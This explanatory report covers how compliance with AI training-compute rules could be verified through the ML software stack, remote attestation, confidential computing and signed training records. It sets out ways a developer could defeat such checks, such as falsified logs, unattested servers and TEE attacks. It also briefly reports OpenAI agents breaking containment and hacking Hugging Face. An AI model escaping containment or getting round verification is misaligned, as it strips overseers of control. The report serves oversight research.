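# Where oversight and verification could be built into the machine learning software stack

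## The software stack and what a rule on training needs to know

Training a large AI model means repeating one calculation on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer's own program is a thin top layer of the software required. A framework, a compiler, a driver and the chips' firmware sit beneath it, and a scheduler allocates the machines. Together they make up the software stack. Since 2023 governments have written rules that depend on facts about training runs, chiefly how much computation a run used, and researchers have sketched treaties that would do the same. In each case one party, the prover, claims to have followed the rule, and another, the verifier, has to check the claim. The stack is an obvious place for a check because every operation of a training run passes through it.

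### One training step, from script to chip

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In one training step, the program takes a batch of text, has the model predict each token, and measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss). It then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts them all a little. Researchers write these instructions in a framework, usually PyTorch or JAX, where each takes a line or two of code. At this level, it is still clear what each operation is for. The framework has access to the model's structure, the files the text comes from and the loss. It also has a record of the backward pass and parameter update as they happen, which distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model.

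The chips cannot run that code directly. A compiler turns the framework's calls into kernels, which are small programs that each do one job, such as a single matrix multiplication, on the GPU (the graphics processor on which most training runs). For common jobs, the software uses ready-made kernels from a vendor's library. The compiler works from a graph of operations that gives the size of every array, so it can count the arithmetic before anything runs. For example, multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn floating-point operations (FLOP). The compiler has no information about how many times the program will run or what text it will process.

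The next layer is the driver, the chip vendor's software on the host computer, which loads kernels onto the GPU, reserves memory and sets up the queues of work. Nothing in the driver corresponds to a "loss" or a "training set", but it serves every program that uses the GPU, whatever framework the program uses, if any.

Firmware is the code on small controllers inside the chip. It starts the chip, sets its clock and manages its power. It also has direct access to physical readings, which the software above has to trust it to report correctly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, notes that NVIDIA's H100 GPU already has counters for arithmetic operations (FLOP), instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips, though its designers meant them for debugging.

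A driver or a chip's firmware deals with one machine, but a large training run needs over a thousand. The scheduler, often Slurm or Kubernetes, covers the whole cluster. It decides which machines each job gets and for how long, so it records the number of chips, the hours and the requesting account for every job. These records do not show what a job computed, so a climate simulation and a training run of the same size can look alike.

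Facts about a run are most meaningful near the top of the stack, where they are also easiest to alter. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that anyone in charge of a machine can modify or replace its software, whereas a chip with secure boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. The firmware is therefore harder to alter, but it has no record of whose text the model is reading.

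### Hooks

A hook is a point in the stack where a check can observe, record, sign or refuse what passes through it. An observing hook keeps a record. An attesting hook signs a statement that a distant verifier can rely on. It typically uses remote attestation, in which a hardware key signs a report of which software a machine loaded. An enforcing hook stops work that breaks a rule. Ansari's survey sorts its mechanisms similarly, into monitoring, verification and enforcement. One hook could do all three. For example, a scheduler might log that a job took 10,000 chips, sign the log for a regulator, or block the job if it has no permit.

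These functions have different requirements. Petrie and Aarne, who propose attaching a separate, auditable processor to each AI chip, distinguish guarantees about past work from guarantees about future work. A guarantee about past work requires only that tampering leave traces, while one about future work requires a mechanism that can restrict the chip and that the owner cannot later disable. Mistakes are also more disruptive in enforcement, because a false refusal idles the cluster, whereas a false alarm in a log leads only to an investigation. This is presumably why rare false positives are among Petrie and Aarne's design goals.

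A bypass is any way of running the work so that a hook fails to detect it or reports it wrongly. Whether one exists depends on who is trying to get around the hook and on what the hook has to establish.

### The properties rules refer to, and an example run

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules on models, data and code, such as a limit on the number of operations used to train a model or on its score on a test of dangerous abilities. They argue that, whatever the rule, much of the verification problem is to establish which models, data and code actually ran and then run the desired tests on them. The properties of a training run that matter most are total compute, the number of chips, whether the work is training or inference, the data, the size of the model, and the evaluations the developer has carried out.

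An example run makes these concrete. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. A standard approximation puts the compute at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Two of the six come from the forward pass, where each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and the other four come from the backward pass, which does about twice the work. So

6 × (1 × 10^11 parameters) × (1.5 × 10^13 tokens) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

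If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of the H100's peak rate at 16-bit precision, the run takes 2.25 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 6.25 million chip-hours. That is 26 days on 10,000 chips. If each step handles 16 million tokens, the training loop repeats roughly 940,000 times, once every 2.4 seconds.

| Property | In the example run | Where the stack holds it most directly |
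|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Compiler (FLOP per step) with framework (number of steps); counters on the chip |
| Number of chips | 10,000 for 26 days | Scheduler |
| Training or inference | Training | Framework |
| Data | 15 trillion tokens | Framework |
| Model size | 100 billion parameters | Framework; compiler, from array sizes |
| Evaluations done | None until there is a model to test | Separate inference jobs, before or after the run ends |

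The last row differs from the others because an evaluation is a separate workload from the training run. A verifier therefore has to establish both that the test took place and that it used the model this run produced.

Even total compute, the easiest of the properties to count, is hard to determine from a single layer. The scheduler's records would show 6.25 million chip-hours, but to convert that to FLOP the verifier must know how efficiently the chips were working. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, the total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At 5 × 10^14, which a well-tuned program might reach, it is 1.1 × 10^25. The difference would matter in Europe, where the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between the two totals.

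### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, case by case, as the think tank Third Way notes. The example run would be a tenth below the threshold, and training on another 1.7 trillion tokens of text would put it over.

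In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations for most models. It set another for computing clusters with fast networking, at a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as evidence that compute reporting is administratively workable, but concedes that nobody tested whether such reports would be accurate when a developer had reason to mislead.

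Congress has passed nothing in its place, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. All three define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. As of December 2026, only California's law, SB 53, is in force. Illinois's act and New York's amended act take effect on 1 January 2027, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states' laws could be challenged or pre-empted under a later federal order, Executive Order 14365, KPMG (2026) warns.

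The count in the Illinois act covers the original training run and any material modifications to an earlier model, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. A meter that measures only one run does not produce that total. Someone has to add up runs that may be months apart and on different clusters, and show that they all went into the same model.

Ansari finds that the EU and US regimes, like the UK's voluntary one, currently rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking whether a figure is accurate or whether the developer has disclosed every relevant run. California deliberately trusts companies to disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and gives public bodies the power to verify it, according to *Trust but Verify* by Ziosi and colleagues (2026). Illinois goes further and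 will require independent auditors, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini says is a first for a US state. An auditor can examine a company's records, but those records still come from software that the company runs.

### Capable models below the line

Regulators adopted compute as a measure because it seemed to track capability. According to Caputo (2025), when progress came from scaling up pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, regulators could follow chips and energy to see who was scaling, and could roughly predict what a run would yield. A disclosure from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has weakened the case for that link. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

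The figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, so leaving out that phase would not explain the low number. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov observed that "most" is compatible with Anthropic's largest models lying above the line. That would fit with a remark by David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, who put leading frontier models at about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

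By setting their definition at 10^26 FLOPs, the state laws leave out most of this year's models from Anthropic, a leading developer. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew this conclusion himself, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, but Sacks objects that it could impose costs on smaller developers. McCandlish also blamed reliance on the compute threshold for a gap in regulation that left out an incident in which OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

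Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26, because training runs keep growing and a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. But better algorithms also let capable models fall below a threshold that would once have covered them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) takes probably the most defensible view, treating a threshold as a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and that regulators should update and combine with other measures. On that view, the Anthropic figures are a reason to move the threshold and rely on it less, but not to stop measuring compute, which McCandlish still calls an important foundation of AI research.

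Lowering the threshold does make the counting harder. At the example's rate, 10,000 chips need 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and 29 days to reach 10^25. A cluster of 1,000 chips could cross the lower threshold within a year. There are many more clusters of that size to watch, and they are easier to overlook. backslashN, who started the LessWrong discussion, feared that this would weaken most proposed international agreements, which assume that unmonitored clusters are too small to matter. The worry seems right for undeclared work, meaning computation that the prover has not reported, but it applies much less to metering the runs that a developer has declared.

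Relying less on compute also has a drawback, because the alternatives sit higher in the stack. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan objects that loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Other proposals would limit the compute used to improve AI capabilities. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to define that category, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have companies log every workload with its GPU-hours, user, model and data. A chip can count operations but can't measure loss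 or identify a researcher's purpose, so these rules depend on the layers that a prover can most easily rewrite.

### Who might defeat a check

How much that dependence matters turns on who the prover is. Four possible adversaries differ in the access they start with.

A *tenant* rents computing time and controls only its own programs. These include the framework and the compiler, and also the driver when the provider rents out whole virtual machines. The tenant doesn't control the scheduler or the firmware. The cloud provider can therefore monitor a tenant on the verifier's behalf, and Petrie and Aarne think such trusted intermediaries could work for domestic regulation.

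An *operator* runs the machines, controls all their software, including the scheduler, and can physically open them. A developer that trains in its own data centre is both operator and prover, so there is no intermediary between it and the records. It normally doesn't have the key used to sign firmware.

The chip vendor holds that key and also designed the circuits that any report from the hardware depends on. A regulator in the vendor's home country may trust the vendor, but a rival government may not. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for any verification built into chips.

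A *state* can combine all of this. It can compel operators and vendors under its jurisdiction, put well-equipped laboratories to work on the hardware, and build undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues require verification to work even against states determined to conceal a violation. They judge that approaches relying on chips, or on devices attached to them, will probably remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure progress substantially.

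## What remote attestation proves about software

An operator can rewrite any check that runs on its own machines, so a remote verifier needs evidence of which software those machines loaded. Remote attestation provides this evidence using a secret key inside the chip, which even the operator is not supposed to be able to read. Chip vendors already sell the technique to companies that want to protect data in rented data centres. Using it to check whether a developer complied with a rule on training is harder, because evidence that a machine loaded certain software establishes compliance only if several other assumptions hold.

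### How a machine produces a report

NVIDIA, for example, fuses a private signing key into each of its recent GPUs at the factory. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software, firmware or host system can access the key. Only the GPU can sign with it, so anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from a genuine GPU. The key and the circuitry around it are the root of trust, which a verifier has to accept without further evidence because no lower layer can check it.

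Secure boot checks NVIDIA's signature on the GPU's firmware at start-up, and the hardware then blocks any change to that firmware until the next reset, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). The host computer goes through a similar chain of checks. Its start-up firmware checks the bootloader's signature, and the operating system has to pass a check before it checks its drivers.

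Secure boot filters what can load, but a verifier also needs a record of what did load. An old firmware version with a known flaw may still carry a valid signature, for example. Each component is therefore measured: before it starts, the component ahead of it in the chain computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does. A common method folds all the hashes into a single running value:

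new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

Later software can add to this value but cannot restore an earlier one, so a modified driver leaves a trace even if it controls everything that happens afterwards.

To get a report, the verifier sends the machine a fresh random number. The hardware signs the measurements together with that number and returns the signed report. Without the random number, an operator could save a report from a clean start last month and send it again today.

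The verifier then checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurements with a list of known-good values. NVIDIA supplies this list for its own firmware and runs an online service that does the comparison. A match means the machine loaded exactly the listed software. The verifier cannot tell from a mismatch whether the difference is harmless.

### Extending protection from the CPU to the GPU

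Confidential computing runs work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read or change. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create a TEE on the CPU for a whole virtual machine. They encrypt its memory and keep out the hypervisor, the operator's software that runs the virtual machines. A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, so by default it is outside the TEE and can't access the data inside.

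Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how NVIDIA extends a virtual machine's protection to the GPU. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and restarts it. The driver inside the protected virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU then agree on an encryption key that nobody else can work out from their messages. Attestation follows, and programs can run on the GPU only after it succeeds. From then on, the CPU puts encrypted data in a shared staging area, and the GPU copies the data and decrypts it internally. Newer GPUs and CPUs can encrypt the link between them directly, which avoids the extra copying. The verifier receives the CPU's measurements of the virtual machine together with the GPU's report on itself.

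Remote attestation is intended for a tenant who wants to keep data private from the machine's operator, such as a hospital with patient records. The tenant is also the verifier, and it wants to check that the operator's machine is running software it already knows, without interference. In oversight of training, the developer wrote the software inside the protected area, and the verifier is an outsider who wants to know what that software does.

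### How far NVIDIA's version reaches, and what it costs

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described NVIDIA's confidential computing as an early-access product for a single machine with an Intel or AMD processor, although NVIDIA's release notes (2024) had already announced general availability for single H100s. It did not support several machines working together or NVIDIA's own Grace CPUs, and NVIDIA did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne were right about its scale, but most of the changes since then have been in that area.

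| NVIDIA system | GPUs in one protected unit | Links between those GPUs | Units in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 | None | 10,000 |
| Hopper, multi-GPU mode | 8 | Unencrypted | 1,250 |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU mode | 8 | Encrypted | 1,250 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Inside the protected domain | 139 |

According to NVIDIA, Hopper's multi-GPU mode puts eight GPUs and four switches in one protected virtual machine, and attestation covers the switches too. Blackwell's version took longer, and NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still listed the B200 with one GPU per virtual machine. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported working eight-GPU systems.

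NVIDIA's Rubin generation introduced protection for a whole rack. NVIDIA unveiled it in January 2026, with partner systems due in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their connections in what NVIDIA calls a unified security domain. The rack hardware is now in full production, but that does not establish whether customers can already use the rack-wide confidential mode.

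A run on 10,000 GPUs would still span 139 such racks, so someone has to combine their reports. In a conference talk in June, Nertney and Gilson (2026) covered NVIDIA's multi-node solution, but also said it was a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system. They reported inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policy. NVIDIA's attestation now extends well beyond a single machine, its limit in 2025, but attestation of a frontier-scale cluster as one system looks unfinished.

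The published slowdowns are small, at least for inference. NVIDIA tested a large open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, on a Blackwell Ultra server with confidential mode on and off. Turning it on reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompts. With long prompts, the loss was at most 3.6%. Most of the slowdown tends to come from a fixed overhead each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work, so small pieces are proportionally slowed the most.

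If the example run from the previous section lost 7.5% of its speed, it would take 28 days instead of 26. But 7.5% is only a guess for training, where thousands of GPUs exchange parameter updates at every step. A test inside one server does not measure how much protecting that traffic would slow the run.

NVIDIA is also now marketing confidential computing to the developers that compute thresholds target. On 21 October it launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer operates and verifies the environment itself, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. Many of the runs that regulators care about could therefore use hardware that supports attestation. However, the cloud provider can observe less, which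 is a drawback for any scheme that relies on it to monitor its tenants.

### From a valid signature to a compliant run

Suppose a rule caps training at 10^25 FLOP. A developer has two identical servers, A and B, which stand for two halves of a data centre. Server A is in confidential mode and has loaded a training script that counts its own operations and stops at the cap. Server B has confidential mode switched off. The verifier receives a valid report from A. To conclude that the developer obeyed the rule, it needs four premises:

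1. The signing key is secret, so only the genuine chip could have signed the report.
2. The measured software is the software that ran.
3. That software enforces the rule, or records what the verifier needs in order to check it.
4. The run in question took place on that machine.

**The key is secret.** Anyone who extracted A's key could sign whatever measurements the verifier expected. Researchers have publicly broken confidential computing environments, in some cases with physical access to the server and in others with control of its hypervisor. A tenant normally has neither kind of access, but an operator has both.

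The CPU vendors have mainly replied that they never promised to withstand such attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel reaffirmed that physical attacks of this type are out of scope for its products. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, as it explains in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, AMD also ruled out of scope a case that required a malicious hypervisor but no physical access. AMD has sometimes offered fixes for flaws it considers out of scope, including, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, one that takes physical access to exploit.

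NVIDIA intends its GPUs to resist basic physical attacks, but not sophisticated ones. But its Hopper and Blackwell systems depend on an Intel or AMD processor for half of the protected area, so in practice they have that processor's weaknesses too.

These limits are reasonable for the product's usual customers, who mainly fear intrusive software and have some confidence in the cloud company's staff, but they are poorly suited to a prover that owns the building. Petrie and Aarne think that software backed by a TEE may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack the checks. Between states, they see it as a stopgap until more trusted hardware exists, preferably with tamper-evident seals and other sensors. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about inference, finding none of 20 governance mechanisms adequate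 against a highly capable state that runs the systems itself. A government that distrusts the chip's vendor has a further reason to doubt the attestation, because the vendor installed the key.

Remote attestation gives stronger evidence that the measured software is what ran for the GPU's firmware than for the training software. The hardware prevents changes to the firmware until the next reset. The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, and the CPU's measurements cover the virtual machine as it started. The training script, its libraries and its settings files usually arrive later, so they appear in the evidence only if a component that the verifier already trusts hashes each file before using it.

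NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, but the example run lasts 26 days. The verifier can request new reports during the run, but a new signature on measurements from the first day gives little evidence about what is running on the twentieth. The verifier therefore needs the virtual machine to block unmeasured software throughout the run. The developer has administrator rights inside its own virtual machine, so the measured software would have to restrict those rights too. Researchers who change their code several times a day would probably find these restrictions irritating.

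Even if the evidence covers everything that ran on A, it does not show whether the software enforces or records the rule. The verifier has only a list of hashes, which identify programs but do not describe what they do. An ordinary copy of PyTorch with no operation counter would yield an equally valid signature. NVIDIA advises customers with privacy obligations that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself", and it does not by itself establish compliance with a rule on training either.

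The company that wrote the firmware supplies its known-good values. No such list exists for a developer's private training script. Someone the verifier trusts would have to read the script, confirm that it counts correctly, and record its hash, then repeat this after every change. The developer may well refuse to show its code to anyone.

Baker and colleagues consider a more practical arrangement, in which the verifier uses attestation to check a fixed layer of system software, and that layer inspects whatever workload the developer loads. The layer's hash would rarely change, and the developer's code could stay on the machine. The inspection is then the difficult part. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how the layer could reliably identify the code, and locate the model and the data, when a developer is trying to disguise them.

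The verifier must assume that the training run took place on the machine that produced the report. The developer might run the compliant script on machine A and train its real model on machine B. Everything in A's report would be true, but the verifier would still reach the wrong conclusion. This is the easiest of the four assumptions to break, because doing so requires no attack on the hardware and no skill beyond running a data centre.

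The software on A can close part of the gap by signing the finished model with a key that exists only inside its protected area. The verifier can then connect that model to that machine, and some proposed training records work this way. With 1,250 servers, the verifier also has to establish that all the reports come from the machines that did the work together. One problem Nertney and Gilson have run into is binding separate components into one trusted system so that nobody can relay or substitute reports.

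Even a perfect link between the model and A would not show what B was used for. The developer could train a second model there, or copy the finished one there and keep training it past the cap. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task. Attestation can help confirm that declared work was as described, but ruling out undeclared work requires accounting for every data centre and its use. NVIDIA's design helps slightly with this inventory. Its confidential container set-up supports only hosts where every GPU is in confidential mode and belongs to the same virtual machine, so in a supported configuration the unattested GPUs are at least in a different server.

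### Why attestation is neither monitoring nor enforcement

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that attestation tools can verify where a workload came from and that it is isolated, but not how it uses the hardware. A machine's attestation evidence would be the same whether its GPUs trained a model for 26 days or sat idle. The H100 has no sealed log that could supply this information, and an operator with full control of the host can reset or falsify the GPU's counters.

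Confidential mode removes some readings that a monitor would want. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode, because an outsider could use them to infer what the tenant is doing. NVIDIA also limits the server's management controller to data on the card's general health. Petrie and Aarne add that the mode stops third-party devices from reading the GPU's memory, which rules out one way of attaching an independent monitor unless NVIDIA changes the design.

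These choices make sense for a hospital but make it harder for a regulator to count FLOP. The most likely solution is to put the monitor inside the protected area, as part of the attested software, and let only its conclusions out. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that security features in chips could ensure the chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis.

Attestation also doesn't stop anyone from running other software. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a TEE makes workload records harder to falsify, but that developers can still use programs with no guarantees built in. Confidential mode is a setting, and the operator of server B left it off.

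Attestation can restrict a machine only when somebody else holds something that the machine needs. In NVIDIA's published design for protected containers, a model stays encrypted until the hardware passes attestation, and a separate service then releases the decryption key. That works well for a company that sends its model to a customer's servers. A developer training its own model already has the code, the data and the parameters, so a verifier has no key to withhold. The verifier would have to create a dependency, for instance through firmware that stops the chip unless a regulator periodically renews its licence.

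## Checks in the training framework

A valid attestation report identifies a training program by its hash but does not describe what the program did. A few extra lines in a PyTorch training script could record the model's architecture, the data, the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters) and the number of steps in a file. Most developers already keep such logs to track their experiments.

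Whoever writes the training script can also change what it logs, and a tenant can do this as easily as an operator.

In the example run, the script could report 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which gives the verifier 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The parameter count is fairly easy to check if the verifier receives the finished model, but the token count can't be read from the weights in the same way. If the developer really trained on 17 trillion tokens while the log showed 15 trillion, the true total would be 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold. The scheduler would have recorded 7.1 million chip-hours instead of 6.25 million, and the two records together would imply that the chips ran at about 36% of their peak rate instead of 40%. Both rates are ordinary, so the verifier would have little reason for suspicion. The verifier would therefore need evidence of how the token count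 was produced before relying on it.

### Signing what went in and what came out

Hardware can sign a record that ties the finished weights to the code and data used to produce them. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, a proof of concept that the startup Mithril Security built with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in most servers that stores measurements in registers and signs them on request. On a rented machine, the cloud provider supplies a virtual TPM.

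AICert starts a virtual machine from a fixed image that anyone can audit, and the TPM measures each layer of software as it loads. AICert then hashes the inputs, including the base model and the training data. The open-source tool Axolotl fine-tunes the base model (trains it further) on that data. Finally, AICert hashes the resulting weights, and the TPM signs all the measurements together. If the developer later swaps in a different dataset or model, its hash will not match the signed one.

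The hashes in this record can't by themselves show that the fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors, although Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier can use the record to confirm both. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* says that AICert certifies only that a specific piece of code ran on some data, and that someone has to verify the content of both independently. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* explains that AICert's verification tool checks the software stack automatically, but users must compare the input and output hashes by hand with files they already have. An auditor who never receives the data therefore has nothing to compare its hash with.

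The record also includes a compute figure, which AICert copies from the training library's report. Mithril Security considers this more accurate than multiplying the GPU's peak speed by the training time, and it probably is, provided that the library counts correctly. But the figure covers only one run, because the record lists the base model as a file with a hash and leaves out the compute used to produce it. For a cumulative total like the one in the Illinois act, an auditor would need a record of every run, starting with the one that began from random weights.

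AICert treats the cloud provider as trusted. That may be reasonable for a tenant, but a developer with its own data centre would take the provider's place and supply the virtual TPM itself. The project is also at an early stage. According to Aguirre and Millet, it supports only fine-tuning, only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and only with public data, and it has had no third-party audit. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* warns against using it in production.

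Another startup, EQTY Lab, announced a commercial system called Verifiable Compute in December 2024 (EQTY Lab, 2024). It depends less on the cloud provider and runs inside Intel's TDX and the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs. According to Petrie and Aarne's summary of the company's white paper, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software that the machine loads when it starts, and a temporary session key signs any code or data that arrives later. The session key therefore covers the training scripts and datasets that start-up measurements usually miss.

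In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison of EQTY Lab writes that the resulting certificates cover which data a workflow used, which code processed it, where, and on whose behalf. Morrison puts the overhead at 10% of the compute. The system can also enforce rules. EQTY Lab describes a "governance gate" that halts an AI system if it fails a mandatory control.

EQTY Lab's manifest leaves out the contents of the model and the data, which protects trade secrets but limits what a reader can conclude. Petrie and Aarne assume that the auditor receives detailed logs containing all the software and data, then checks by hand that the workload complied. For the example run, those logs would contain the training code, every change made to it over 26 days, and 15 trillion tokens of text. A computer can match the hashes quickly, but someone still has to judge whether the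 text is what the developer claims. For instance, if another model wrote part of the text, the count leaves out the compute used to write it.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose condensing the records so that they disclose less. Each chip's auditable processor would issue a signed receipt for its share of the work. The processors would then combine the receipts into a single claim, such as that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. This suits quantities that a machine can add up. For the content of the data, they suggest verifying that everything came from known, audited datasets, which they call a naive solution. They doubt that a machine could check a vague claim, such as that a model is "safe".

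### Testing a training transcript

Before these systems appeared, researchers had asked whether a verifier could check a training record without trusting the machine that produced it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defined a proof of training data as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. In the paper's version, the developer hands over a transcript containing the data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). The verifier then checks the transcript for signs of forgery.

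One safeguard fixes a training run's random choices in advance. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash to generate the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes both, so the developer can't take a finished model and work backwards to an innocent-looking dataset that would have produced it.

The other safeguard uses a quirk of training. A model briefly overfits to text it has just processed, so its loss on that text is unusually low for a while. Choi and colleagues measure the effect for a piece of text *d* and a checkpoint *W* as

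memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average loss of *W* on held-out text − loss of *W* on *d*.

If the transcript is honest, this value should jump at the checkpoint right after the model processed *d*.

To test the idea, Choi and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The jump appeared where they expected it. They found the same pattern in published checkpoints of the Pythia models, and it was clearer in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 70-million-parameter one. The jump seemed weaker near the end of training, when each update is smaller. The tests exposed transcripts that spliced two runs together or contained invented checkpoints, and they flagged runs that had skipped some of the declared data.

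Undeclared data was harder to find. Choi and colleagues added 50% more text to one segment of a run, and the memorisation test did not detect it, because a verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the discrepancy. The 2 trillion hidden tokens in the example are also undeclared additions. Retraining a few random segments would probably expose them if the developer had spread them evenly over the run, but Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

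The new tests use an estimated 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any retraining. For the example run, that is about 81,000 chip-hours. The verifier also needs the data, the weights, the code and hardware similar enough to repeat part of the run. A more serious limit today is that the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data and nobody can hash that data in advance.

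### Records from 2025 and 2026

Later systems mostly return to hardware signatures but make the signed record more specific. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) runs training in a protected virtual machine with an H100 in confidential mode. The signed evidence contains hashes of the model's architecture, the training data, the settings, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the finished weights. Together, these hashes support the claim that a specific training procedure produced this model from these inputs.

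The data posed a practical problem, because a large dataset stays on an ordinary disk, where the operator could alter it between the check and its use. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. Training reads records in random order, so a running hash of the usual kind would give a different result every time. PAL\*M multiplies the hashes instead:

dataset hash = h(record 1, index 1) × h(record 2, index 2) × … (mod *q*),

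where *q* is a large prime number. The product is the same in any order, and including each record's index means that swapping two records changes it.

Training GPT-2 on a collection of books took 425 minutes with this hashing and 401 without, a difference of about 6%. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, the program had to hash it only once, which removed nearly all the overhead. Each record of 1,024 tokens took about 2.4 milliseconds to hash. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would need roughly 9,900 hours of processor time, or eight hours for each of the example's 1,250 servers. Hashing would not be much of an obstacle at frontier scale, but combining the evidence might be. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested a single GPU and left distributed training to future work, including what happens when some machines are corrupt. They also excluded physical attacks, so an operator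 with physical access to the servers remains a threat.

PAL\*M can issue the same kind of evidence for preparing a dataset or testing a model. A verifier could link the certificates through their hashes and confirm that an evaluation used the model produced by the declared run. *Attestable Audits* (2025) focuses on linking evaluations to models. It describes signed benchmark results that include hashes of the weights and the audit code, while keeping the weights and the test questions hidden.

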